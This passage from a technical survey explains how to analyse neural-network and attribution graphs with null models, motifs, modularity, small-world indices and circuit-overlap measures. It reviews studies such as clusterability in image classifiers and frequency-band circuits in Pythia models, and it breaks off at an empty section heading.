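| Shuffled weights | The set of weights in each layer | The arrangement of the weights matters as well as their sizes |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the way of choosing starting weights | Training produced the structure |

Random edges and plain degree-preserving swaps are too weak as null models for a transformer. They allow edges from later layers to earlier ones, so a measure that depends on direction will differ from the null whatever the model has learned. Common software may offer nothing stricter. For example, the R function *motif_census* lets the user preserve either the degrees or only the number of edges. This is one reason to include the null model in the graph contract.

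Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is the most direct test of what training contributes. This is easy with weight graphs but harder with attribution graphs, because the researcher would first have to train a transcoder on the untrained network.

### Swaps and z-scores

The usual way to randomise a directed graph while keeping its degrees is to swap edges:

1. Pick two edges at random, u→v and x→y.
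2. Exchange their targets to get u→y and x→v. Every node still has the same number of incoming and outgoing edges.
3. Undo the swap if it connects a node to itself or duplicates an existing edge.
4. Repeat many times, often ten or more swaps per edge, and save the result as one random graph.

To keep the number of edges between each pair of layers the same, the program accepts a swap only if the two sources are in the same layer or the two targets are. Suppose one edge runs from layer 1 to layer 2 and another from layer 3 to layer 4. Swapping their targets would create an edge from layer 3 back to layer 2, which the model does not allow. In an attribution graph, the program also has to reject swaps that create an edge from a later token to an earlier one.

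The z-score measures how far the real graph is from the random ones:

z = (observed value − mean of the random graphs) / standard deviation of the random graphs.

If the real graph contains 30 copies of a pattern and the random graphs contain 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the z-score is 2.5. People often convert z-scores to p-values by assuming that the random counts follow a bell curve, but counts of rare patterns may not. It is safer to report the share of random graphs that contain at least as many copies of the pattern as the real one. With 50 random graphs, the smallest possible p-value from this method is 1/51, or about 0.02.

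The example graph contains two feedforward loops, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. C affects O directly and through E, and so does D. The graph has no reciprocal pairs (two nodes with edges in both directions). It is small enough to list every graph with the same in-degree and out-degree at each node. There are 26, but only two have all their edges running from an earlier layer to a later one.

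| Null model | Versions | Mean number of loops | z for loops | Mean number of reciprocal pairs | z for reciprocal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same degrees | 26 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 0.46 | −0.9 |
| Same degrees and layers | 2 | 2 | Undefined | 0 | Undefined |

These figures count a loop only if its three nodes have no other edges among them. Against the weaker null, loops seem more common than expected and reciprocal pairs less common. Both differences disappear when the null preserves the layers. The two remaining versions differ only in which token connects to C and which to D, so both have two loops and no reciprocal pairs. The standard deviation is therefore zero, and the z-score is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

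### Modularity and normalised cut

Modularity measures whether edges fall inside communities more often than the nodes' degrees would predict. For an undirected, weighted graph, the score is

Q = Σ [W(c)/m − γ (S(c)/2m)²], summed over communities c,

where W(c) is the edge weight inside a community, S(c) is the total edge weight at its nodes and m is the weight of all edges in the graph. The second term is the share of weight expected inside the community if edges joined nodes at random, in proportion to each node's total weight. The resolution parameter γ is normally 1, and raising it favours smaller communities. For directed graphs, *A Path Already Walked* points out that the researcher also has to specify a directed null.

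Normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much edge weight crosses the boundaries between groups:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving group c) / S(c), summed over groups c.

A lower n-cut means better separation. Ignoring the direction of the edges, the two best divisions of the example graph by modularity are:

| Communities | Modularity | N-cut |
|---|---|---|
| A, C / B, D, E, O | 0.289 | 0.34 |
| A, C / B, D / E, O | 0.290 | 1.14 |

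The two divisions have almost equal modularity scores but suggest different mechanisms. The two-community division groups "say Austin" with "Dallas" and "Texas", while the three-community division puts it in a separate group with the output. A γ of 0.9 favours two communities, and a γ of 1.1 favours three. Near-ties like this can also occur in large graphs, so before labelling a community it helps to check which nodes stay together when the search is rerun or γ changes slightly.

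The n-cut is clearly lower, and therefore better, for two groups than for three, but this is partly because it adds up a term for each group. Dividing it by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge weight that crosses the group's boundary, which is 17% for two groups and 38% for three. Raw n-cuts are comparable only between divisions with the same number of groups.

Modularity scores need to be compared with those of random graphs, even though the modularity formula includes a null model. The null model gives the expected score for one fixed division, but researchers report the highest score among many divisions, so random graphs searched in the same way usually have positive modularity too. The null model also assigns expected weight to connections that cannot exist. In the example, it assigns a weight of 1.6 × 1.9 / 8 = 0.38 to the pair C and D, which cannot be connected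 because they are in the same layer.

### Clusterability in image classifiers

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made one of the first systematic comparisons of this kind in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They turned image classifiers into undirected graphs, using the absolute values of the network weights as edge weights. They then divided the neurons into 12 clusters with spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to group strongly connected neurons. For most networks, they also made 50 versions with the weights shuffled within each layer and clustered them in the same way.

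Their main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and no convolutions. They trained five per setting, some with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and some with pruning, which removed 90% of the weights. These are the results for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set):

| Training | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
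|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut, and dropout widened the gap between real and shuffled networks. Even with both, about 70% of a cluster's edge weight still crossed its boundary on average (the n-cut divided by the 12 clusters), compared with 77% after shuffling.

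With the L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero during training, the shuffled networks instead split into clusters much more cleanly than the real ones. N-cut can become very low when a few small groups of neurons have almost no connections to the rest. Filan and colleagues saw this in some networks trained with an L2 penalty and retrained them. Something similar may have happened in the L1 shuffles, in which case their low scores are a poor measure of how cleanly the bulk of the network divides.

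None of the 40 small pruned convolutional networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. In VGG, a larger type, all five networks did when pruning was combined with dropout, but none did with pruning alone.

Six well-known classifiers, trained by other researchers on ImageNet photographs, were each more clusterable than nearly all of their 100 shuffles. However, a large z-score doesn't mean a large difference. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles had a mean of 4.185 and a standard deviation of only 0.001, so its n-cut was about 60 standard deviations below the mean but only 1.4% lower. The digit networks with dropout and pruning were 23 standard deviations below their shuffles but almost 10% lower.

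The result also depended on the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned networks, comparing each with 320 shuffles. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, 116 of 120 results beat every shuffle, but with two clusters, none of 40 did.

To check whether training always creates clusters, the researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. Networks that could not learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles, even after pruning. When the researchers cut the data set to 3,000 images, all ten networks without dropout memorised it and were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, and lower values mean stronger clustering. The gap was slightly larger than for pruned networks that had learned real digits without dropout. So clusters form as a network fits its data, even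 when the labels are arbitrary. Because memorising such labels requires no meaningful division of labour, finding clusters is weak evidence that a network has parts with distinct functions.

Another control shuffled only the nonzero weights of pruned networks, so every connection stayed in place. The real networks were still more clusterable than the shuffled ones, so the choice of which connections to prune did not explain all of the clustering. N-cut also has the same rescaling problem as other weight measures.

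### Whether clusters match functions

A task with two separate parts gives a better chance of finding meaningful clusters. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side in one image. In one version, both digits came from the same class, which was the label. In the other, the digits were independent and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process the halves separately before combining them. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of shuffled networks for the sum task and 0.11 below for the matching digits. With pictures of clothing, the gaps were closer, at 0.41 for the sum task and 0.35 for matching pictures. The digit result fits the idea that clusters reflect parallel work, but an overall score cannot show that each half of the image had its own cluster.

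A unit's function can also be defined in more than one way. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the hidden units (neurons) of 249 small digit classifiers by maximising modularity. Some of their similarity measures depended on how units respond to inputs, and others on how units affect the output or the error. Suppose two units are both active whenever the image shows a 7, but one raises the score for "7" and the other lowers the score for "1". A measure based on activity groups them together, but one based on their effects on the outputs may separate them.

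The input-based measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, as did the output-based ones, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. This mismatch was also present in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it slightly. Much of the agreement among the output-based measures also existed before training. Communities based on activations, such as the groups of attention heads that Huang and colleagues found, may therefore differ from communities based on effects in the same model.

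Dropout raised modularity more than either weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but units within a cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another when dropout switched it off. This may also explain why dropout made the weight graphs of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. If so, a higher modularity score partly measures redundancy rather than division into specialised parts.

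Language models add the problem of deciding which functions to look for. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied three models from the Llama 2 family with about 7 billion parameters each. The nodes of their graph, which they call modules, are whole weight matrices, seven per layer. They built the graph in four steps:

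1. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 which cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, were needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice data sets.
2. They pruned the model separately for each data set. A matrix got a high score if most of its weights survived and the model's accuracy changed little.
3. They combined the two sets of scores to estimate how much each skill relied on each matrix.
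4. They joined each pair of matrices with an edge whose weight was the sum, over all skills, of the product of their scores.

An edge in this graph means that two matrices have high scores for the same skills, not that one sends information to the other. Bhandari and colleagues found communities with the Louvain method, which moves nodes between groups to raise modularity and then merges the groups into larger ones. They also built a matching graph with the skills as nodes.

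The communities of skills did not match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. The researchers compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. The index stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and level of pruning. The communities of matrices did have significantly different mixes of skills, but this shows only that the scores were unevenly distributed.

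As a more practical test, Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the matrices in the community linked to the skills relevant to each group of data sets. This changed the weights more than training a random set of the same size, but gave no clear gain in accuracy. Training every matrix worked best. They conclude that skills are spread across the model and compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals. The result supports the claim that skills are spread out better than it supports the comparison with brains, because communities that reflected nothing useful would also perform no better than random sets.

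The communities may, for example, partly separate types of matrix. With one of the two pruning methods, attention and MLP matrices kept clearly different shares of their weights. A null model that shuffled the scores only among matrices of the same type would show how much community structure remains after accounting for matrix type.

*A Path Already Walked* proposes a stricter standard, under which communities that match independently labelled functions, such as copying or refusing, no better than chance would count against a claim of modularity. The skill communities fail a test of this kind, although a chatbot assigned the labels by reading the questions, without measurements of the model.

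### The small-world index

A small-world graph has tightly knit neighbourhoods, like a lattice, but short paths between distant nodes, like a random graph. Brain researchers have often used this idea to describe how a network could combine local specialisation with fast communication. A common index is

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand),

where L is the mean shortest path and C is the clustering coefficient, the average share of a node's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. The values marked "rand" are averages over random graphs. People usually call a graph small-world if σ is well above 1.

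The small-world index σ depends strongly on density. In a random graph, the chance that two neighbours of a node are connected equals the density, so C_rand is approximately the density too. Since C can't exceed 1, C/C_rand can reach about 100 at a density of 0.01 but only about 2 at a density of 0.5. A dense graph therefore can't have a high σ, however it is organised.

Graph size also affects σ, because larger graphs tend to be less dense. With ten neighbours per node and a C of 0.5, C/C_rand is 5 in a graph of 101 nodes and 50 in a graph of 1,001. If path lengths stay close to those of the random graphs, the larger graph has about ten times the σ, even though the typical neighbourhood looks the same. *A Path Already Walked* proposes testing whether small-world structure increases as models grow, and this effect complicates that test. Giving all models the same density would remove the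 effect, but nodes in larger models would then have more neighbours on average.

Small choices can decide whether a graph counts as clustered. In the example graph, A and B have only one neighbour each, so they have no pairs of neighbours. The average clustering coefficient is 0.33 if they count as zero and 0.50 if they are left out. The density without directions, 0.47, lies between the two. A fair comparison has to use the same rule for the random graphs. Ignoring directions also creates paths that do not exist in the model, such as the four-step route from A through C, E and D to B.

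Removing weak edges can raise σ by accident, because disconnected pairs drop out of the average and the mean path length falls. Global efficiency avoids this, but *A Path Already Walked* warns that dense attention can make some efficiency measures trivial, since almost every node is then one step from every other.

The forced triangles in correlation graphs also raise C. This is a familiar problem in brain research, where many graphs are built from correlated activity. By contrast, the weight graph of a plain MLP has no triangles because its edges connect only neighbouring layers, so C and σ are both zero whatever the network has learned.

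Rich clubs, groups of high-degree nodes with many edges among themselves, also need to be compared with random graphs. The index in *A Path Already Walked* divides the edge density among nodes above a given degree by the density among the same nodes in random graphs with the same degrees. Without this correction, most graphs with hubs would seem to have a rich club, because nodes with many edges often connect to each other by chance. Kendiukhov's map of the Geneformer model can't be used to test whether its hubs form a rich club, because they are all in layer 5 and the map contains no edges within that layer.

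### Feedforward loops and the residual stream

A motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs more often in a network than in comparable random graphs. The idea dates from a 2002 paper by Milo and colleagues on gene regulation, food webs, electronic circuits and other networks. IEEE's *Network motifs* explains that the same pattern can be a motif in one network but not in another, because the definition depends on the null model.

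Motif studies often start with a triad census, which sorts every set of three nodes into 16 types by the directed edges among them. *Graph motifs, dyad census and triad census*, part of the manual for the graph library igraph, defines a mutual pair as two nodes with edges in both directions. Nine of the 16 types contain at least one mutual pair, and another is a three-node cycle. An attribution graph can have only the remaining six: no edges, one edge, a chain, one source with two targets, two sources with one target, and the feedforward loop.

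The feedforward loop has attracted the most attention. It consists of the edges X→Y, Y→Z and X→Z, so X affects Z both directly and through Y. Biologists also consider whether the two paths have the same effect. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) calls a loop coherent if both paths have the same sign and incoherent if their signs differ. Both loops in the example graph are coherent. If the direct edge from D to O were negative, the loop formed by D, E and O would be incoherent. A triad census ignores signs, so it counts the two kinds together.

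Lindsey and colleagues described the shortcut in the Dallas circuit as part of a coherent feedforward loop. In some gene networks, a coherent loop can filter out brief signals, because the target responds only if the signal lasts long enough to arrive by both routes. A transformer calculates each feature once per token, so there is no duration to detect. A loop could still make a feature depend on two contributions if neither alone could push it past its threshold.

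Residual connections make feedforward loops easy to form. If X affects Y and Y affects Z, X's output is usually still in the residual stream when Z reads from it, so X can also affect Z directly. In an MLP without residual connections, X cannot bypass Y's layer to reach Z, so feedforward loops are impossible. A large number of loops in a transformer may therefore reflect the architecture more than anything learned during training.

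The choice of transcoder also affects the number of loops. Suppose a per-layer transcoder represents the strengthening of one concept as a chain of eight features, each with an edge to every later one. Every set of three features forms a loop, so the chain contains 56 loops. A cross-layer transcoder that replaces the chain with one feature removes them all. Feature splitting also adds loops, but fewer. Dividing "Texas" into two features raises the number in the example graph from two to three.

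Motif counts are also not independent observations, because the same edge can belong to many copies of a motif. Chen, Matejek and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks*, warn that counts can mislead for this reason. Ten nodes with every forward edge between them have 45 edges but 120 feedforward loops, with each edge in eight of them. One dense group of nodes can therefore produce a high z-score for the whole graph, even if loops elsewhere are no more common than expected.

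### Motif counts in 99 attribution graphs

Michael J. Kenney applied this method to language models in Circuit-Motifs, which Neuronpedia lists among its community projects. A forum post from February 2026 describes the results for 99 attribution graphs of 24 to 433 nodes each. The post is not peer-reviewed, and the forum's automatic filter rejected it for relying on text written by a language model, so its figures need independent confirmation.

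The analysis compares each graph's triad census with those of 1,000 random graphs. Feedforward loops were more common in all 99 graphs than in their random counterparts, with a mean z-score of 25.7. Five patterns with reciprocal edges were less common in nearly every graph, with mean z-scores between −15 and −17.

The negative scores conflict with the post's description of its random graphs. According to the post, these graphs kept each node's degrees and let edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. Such graphs could not contain reciprocal edges, so the real and random counts would both be zero and the z-scores would be undefined, as in the example graph. A score of −15 means that reciprocal edges were common in the random graphs, so at least some of their edges must have run backwards.

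This could also raise the z-score for feedforward loops. If half of the possible forward edges between three layers of ten nodes are chosen at random, the graph has on average 150 edges and 125 feedforward loops. If the same number of edges can join any two nodes in either direction, the average falls to about 71 loops, because some triangles become cycles and others gain reciprocal edges. The layered graph would therefore seem rich in loops even though its edges were chosen at random. The mean of 25.7 may partly or entirely reflect the order of the layers.

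The comparison between tasks has the same weakness. The post reports that 11 of the 16 triad types had significantly different z-scores across categories such as arithmetic, code and safety. Only six types can occur in an attribution graph, so at least five of the 11 differences involve patterns that never occur in the real graphs. The z-scores of these patterns depend only on the random graphs, which depend on the size and degrees of the real ones. The impossible patterns may also explain part of the high similarity between tasks, since they have negative scores almost everywhere.

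Larger graphs also had larger z-scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the number of edges and the score for loops. Dividing each graph's 16 scores by the square root of the sum of their squares reduced this correlation to −0.02. This normalization makes graphs of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't correct scores based on the wrong null model.

A comparison of per-layer and cross-layer transcoders is more informative, because it used the same model and the same 21 prompts for both. Feedforward loops were the most prominent pattern in all 21 per-layer graphs. In 13 of the 21 cross-layer graphs, simple chains were slightly more prominent. One would expect this if cross-layer features replace chains of similar features, although the same doubts about the null model apply.

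A more convincing study would randomise the graph before pruning it, with swaps that respect layers and token positions, then prune the random graphs the same way as the real one. Pruning keeps nodes and edges that contribute to the output, so pruning alone can make certain patterns more common. Counting coherent and incoherent loops separately would show whether the extra routes reinforce or oppose each other. If the aim is only to tell graphs apart, raw triad counts may be enough, and *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* uses them to predict errors.

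## Comparing two circuits

Researchers compare circuits to find out whether two tasks use the same mechanism, whether a mechanism survives further training, or whether repeating a search finds the same circuit. Circuits from one model have the same set of possible nodes and edges, so a program can compare them edge by edge. The result is harder to interpret, because two circuits can share few edges and still perform the same task about equally well.

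### Overlap, weights and edit distance

The most common measure is Jaccard overlap. For circuits with edge sets A and B,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Node overlap uses the same formula for nodes. An overlap of 0.5 means that two circuits of equal size share two-thirds of their edges, not half.

Plain overlap counts weak and strong edges equally. Weighted overlap adds up the smaller of each edge's two weights and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

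J(weighted) = Σ min(w(A), w(B)) / Σ max(w(A), w(B)).

An edge missing from a circuit has a weight of zero there, and all weights must be non-negative.

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes, such as adding or deleting a node or an edge, that turns one graph into the other. The following table compares the original example graph with two altered versions, matching nodes by name:

| Altered version | Node overlap | Edge overlap | Weighted edge overlap | Edit distance |
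|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges below 0.35 removed | 6/6 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 3.5/4.0 = 0.88 | 2 |
| "Texas" split into two features | 5/8 = 0.63 | 4/13 = 0.31 | 2.1/6.9 = 0.30 | 12 |

Splitting "Texas" in two doesn't change what the graph computes, but it lowers every overlap score because neither half is matched to a node in the original. Matching one half to the original "Texas" would reduce the edit distance from 12 to 4. This problem is serious when comparing feature graphs from different transcoders. It doesn't arise for attention heads within one model, because each head has the same identity in every circuit.

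Edit distance also needs to be read alongside circuit size. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 90 have an edit distance of 20, and so do two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 990. The Jaccard overlap is 0.82 for the smaller pair and 0.98 for the larger.

### Overlap by chance

Two circuits with a and b edges, chosen at random from N possible edges, share ab/N edges on average. Their expected overlap is approximately

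J(chance) = (ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N).

A difference in size also limits the overlap, which can't exceed the smaller number of edges divided by the larger. With 1,000 possible edges:

| Circuit sizes | Overlap by chance | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 900 and 900 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 100 and 400 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

An overlap of 0.25 is below chance for two circuits of 500 edges, but for circuits of 100 and 400 edges it means that the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Containment, the share of one circuit's edges that the other includes, describes that relationship better.

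Chance overlap is often higher for nodes than for edges, because a circuit can use most of a model's heads but few of its connections. The circuits in one set described below used, on average, 85% of the heads in the smallest model and 44% in the largest. Two random sets of heads of those sizes would have an expected overlap of about 0.74 and 0.28, respectively.

Random edges are also a lenient baseline, because some components raise the overlap between almost any two circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, an attention sink appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Comparing each circuit with one for an unrelated task gives a stricter baseline.

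### The case for overlap

People usually take high overlap between two circuits to mean that they share a mechanism, and low overlap to mean that they use different ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews several studies that support the first interpretation. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, the Mary and John task and one involving the colours of objects, shared about 78% of their attention heads. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found consistent circuits in Gemma 2B for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish, with a common direction for grammatical number.

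Overlap is more convincing when the shared parts also work in both settings. Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B and identified the heads used for one subtask, continuing a repeated pattern. With only those heads, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy on every type of subtask. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that the algorithm stayed stable during training and across model sizes, even though individual components changed. A measure based only on shared components would have missed some of that consistency.

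Early work on automatic circuit discovery also used overlap to judge success. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) treated the circuits that earlier researchers had identified for three tasks as correct, and measured how well each method recovered their edges without adding others. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from derivatives, did best on two of the tasks.

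This comparison is useful if the reference circuit is complete and unique. But a set of edges can match part of a reference without forming a working circuit. In one comparison from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, EAP selected many heads with no incoming edges. Pruning these heads left nothing when the researchers had asked for 100 or 200 edges. The paper therefore compares methods by faithfulness. On the Mary and John task, circuits from activation patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and a refined version, EAP-IG, levelled off at 0.6.

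### Why one behaviour can have many circuits

There may be no single correct circuit to recover. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested whether each of the network's subgraphs could compute XOR by itself, and many did so with zero error.

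Even a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. XOR can be described as "at least one input is true, but not both", or as "the first is true and the second false, or the reverse". These descriptions use different intermediate steps but always give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. They found perfect matches for each algorithm in more than one place. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that an explanation is unique, though it may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

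In larger models, the search for a circuit also adds variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), another paper by Méloux and colleagues, traces this to three steps. An edge's importance varies between inputs, the search averages it over a limited sample, and a selection rule uses the average to decide whether to keep the edge. The last two steps can amplify small fluctuations into large differences in the circuit's structure.

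For example, suppose a search always selects the same 50 strong edges and picks another 50 at random from 500 edges of nearly equal importance. Two runs would share about 55 edges and have an overlap of 0.38. If the strong edges have a weight of 1 and the others 0.1, the weighted overlap is 0.85. The paper suggests that weighted measures might reveal a stable core of this kind. Its own measures count all edges equally, and its evidence for variation in exact effects is limited to GPT-2 small on two tasks.

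A better estimate of each edge's effect can reduce the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* repeatedly drew new samples from the same data and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. Circuits found with a method called CEAP overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more, with similar faithfulness. The paper ran a separate search for each sentence template because different templates activated distinct circuits. Mixing templates could make these real differences look like instability in the search.

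### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what overlap means. They kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt listed five words, a target word and ten unrelated words, then repeated the first five. The model had to continue with the target word. The words came from one of four frequency bands with the same mix of word lengths or, in a control condition, from all four bands combined in proportion to each word's frequency.

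The researchers used five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they made three independent sets of prompts and used each set to extract a circuit, giving 75 circuits. Their extraction method, ACDC, removes an edge if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. The four larger models completed at least 92.9% of the prompts correctly in every band, while the smallest completed 30% to 67% correctly.

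The table shows the average edge overlaps. The chance values apply the formula above to the average size of each model's circuits:

| Model | Share of edges kept | Overlap by chance | Same band, different prompts | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
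| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the 1.4B model, circuits extracted from different bands have an overlap of about 0.37, while repeating the search on new prompts from the same band gives only 0.385. The overlap of 0.37 therefore doesn't by itself show that rare and common words use different mechanisms. The difference between bands is statistically reliable in all five models, but it is small compared with the variation between repeated searches. Both overlaps are also far above chance, so the circuits have a lot in common.

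Overlap generally falls as the models grow, but the procedure may explain part of the decline. Because of memory limits, ACDC used 256 prompts per circuit for the two smallest models and only 64 for the largest, which probably made the larger models' circuits noisier. A second experiment, described below, used 128 prompts for every model, and overlap still fell from 0.91 to 0.59.

### Whether different circuits do the same work

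The researchers next ran each circuit on prompts from the other bands. Performance was mostly high but uneven. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The rarer-band circuits scored 79.9% and 85.9% on prompts from their own bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words had about a fifth more edges in this model. The size difference would explain why the advantage ran in only one direction. Still, a circuit that loses about 11 points on some inputs isn't fully interchangeable with the others. Extracting circuits of equal size from every band would test the explanation.

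The edges common to all five conditions, called the universal core, recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges labelled as specific to one band raised the accuracy of the largest model's core by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges were labelled for.

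This test is hard to interpret. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition and reports elsewhere that they contribute almost nothing. Yet in every model, adding them closes the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. That would happen if the test added all the edges outside the core, in which case it would largely repeat the earlier transfer test.

A broader core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, gave clearer evidence. It closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. Most of what the circuits needed was therefore common to most conditions, even though ACDC didn't select every useful edge each time.

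The original band still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers suspect that their ablation method caused it, because the advantage was not significant when they replaced activations with averages and disappeared when they used zeros. But using zeros left the three largest models near 0% accuracy, so the bands could hardly be compared. With averages, the gain on other bands fell to 66% of the original gain in the 1.4B model. A small real difference between the bands is still possible.

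Two checks did not depend on which edges ACDC chose. In one, EAP-IG selected quite different edges (overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60), but its circuits also performed at most 4.6 points better on their own band. In the other, the researchers replaced activations at the final position of one prompt with those from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

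### A case with two real mechanisms

A test that finds no difference between two circuits is informative only if it can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse.

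The researchers then applied the same procedure to these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Adding the edges specific to one rule slightly hurt performance on the other, on average. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as different as attention-based copying and a table stored in MLPs, but it may still miss subtler differences in a pretrained model.

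A replication on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, supported the main result. Among the three bands with matched word lengths, edges specific to one band were 94% to 99% as helpful on the other bands as on their own. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the direction of the uneven transfer was reversed in four of the five models. This is consistent with circuit size causing the unevenness in the copying task. In Pythia-410M, however, band-specific edges had a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points on their original band.

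The evidence covers one model family, two simple tasks and one kind of variation. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so two circuits may share an edge but use it at different positions. A separate check found small differences of this kind between bands. The study did not examine features inside components, so rare and common words could still use different parts of the same head.

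### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

The choice between nodes and edges also affects how well a circuit seems to work. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has 50 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 49.

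In the copying study, the universal core of the 1.4B model had an accuracy of about 12% with edge-level evaluation and 85 points higher with source-level evaluation. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model. Source-level evaluation puts the missing edges back, so an incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect.

High node overlap can hide differences in the same way. Two circuits can use the same heads but share no edges, which gives a node overlap of 1 and an edge overlap of 0. If every head has at least one outgoing edge in each circuit, source-level evaluation also gives the two circuits identical scores. Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium share 78% of their heads, which is therefore good evidence that they reuse components but weaker evidence that they reuse the connections between those components.

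### Density across the Pythia models

Circuits from different models have no nodes in common, so researchers often compare their overall shape instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated several standard measures for the 75 copying circuits. In the table, the number of edges per node is an estimate from each model's average density and edge count:

| Model | Attention heads | Density | Diameter | Clustering | Mean path length | Edges per node |
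|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 48 | 0.150 | 2.6 | 0.714 | 1.71 | 7.8 |
| 160M | 144 | 0.079 | 3.3 | 0.703 | 1.89 | 10.5 |
| 410M | 384 | 0.041 | 3.9 | 0.685 | 2.02 | 12.1 |
| 1B | 128 | 0.065 | 3.9 | 0.564 | 2.12 | 7.7 |
| 1.4B | 384 | 0.036 | 4.1 | 0.543 | 2.22 | 9.0 |

The choice of model explained 93% of the variation in density, 68% in clustering and 64% in diameter. Word frequency had no significant effect on any of the three.

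Models with more attention heads mostly have less dense circuits. The model with 48 heads has the densest circuits, and the two with 384 heads have the sparsest. This also explains why the 1B model, which has a third as many heads as the 410M model, has denser circuits. The 160M model is an exception. It has slightly more heads than the 1B model, but its circuits are denser and have more edges per node.

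Density falls by about three-quarters from the smallest model to the largest, but edges per node rise slightly, so most of the fall is the usual effect of graph size on density.

The researchers also chose a pruning threshold for each model. Moving it by one step in the 1.4B model changed the circuit from 2,097 edges to either 1,197 or 3,770. "Model identity" therefore covers both the model and the threshold chosen for it.

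Differences between models can also create misleading correlations. Across all the circuits, those that kept a larger share of the model's edges had a larger share of edges common to every condition, with a correlation of 0.96. Within individual models, the correlation averaged only 0.01, so the strong correlation came almost entirely from combining models of different sizes.

### Graph kernels

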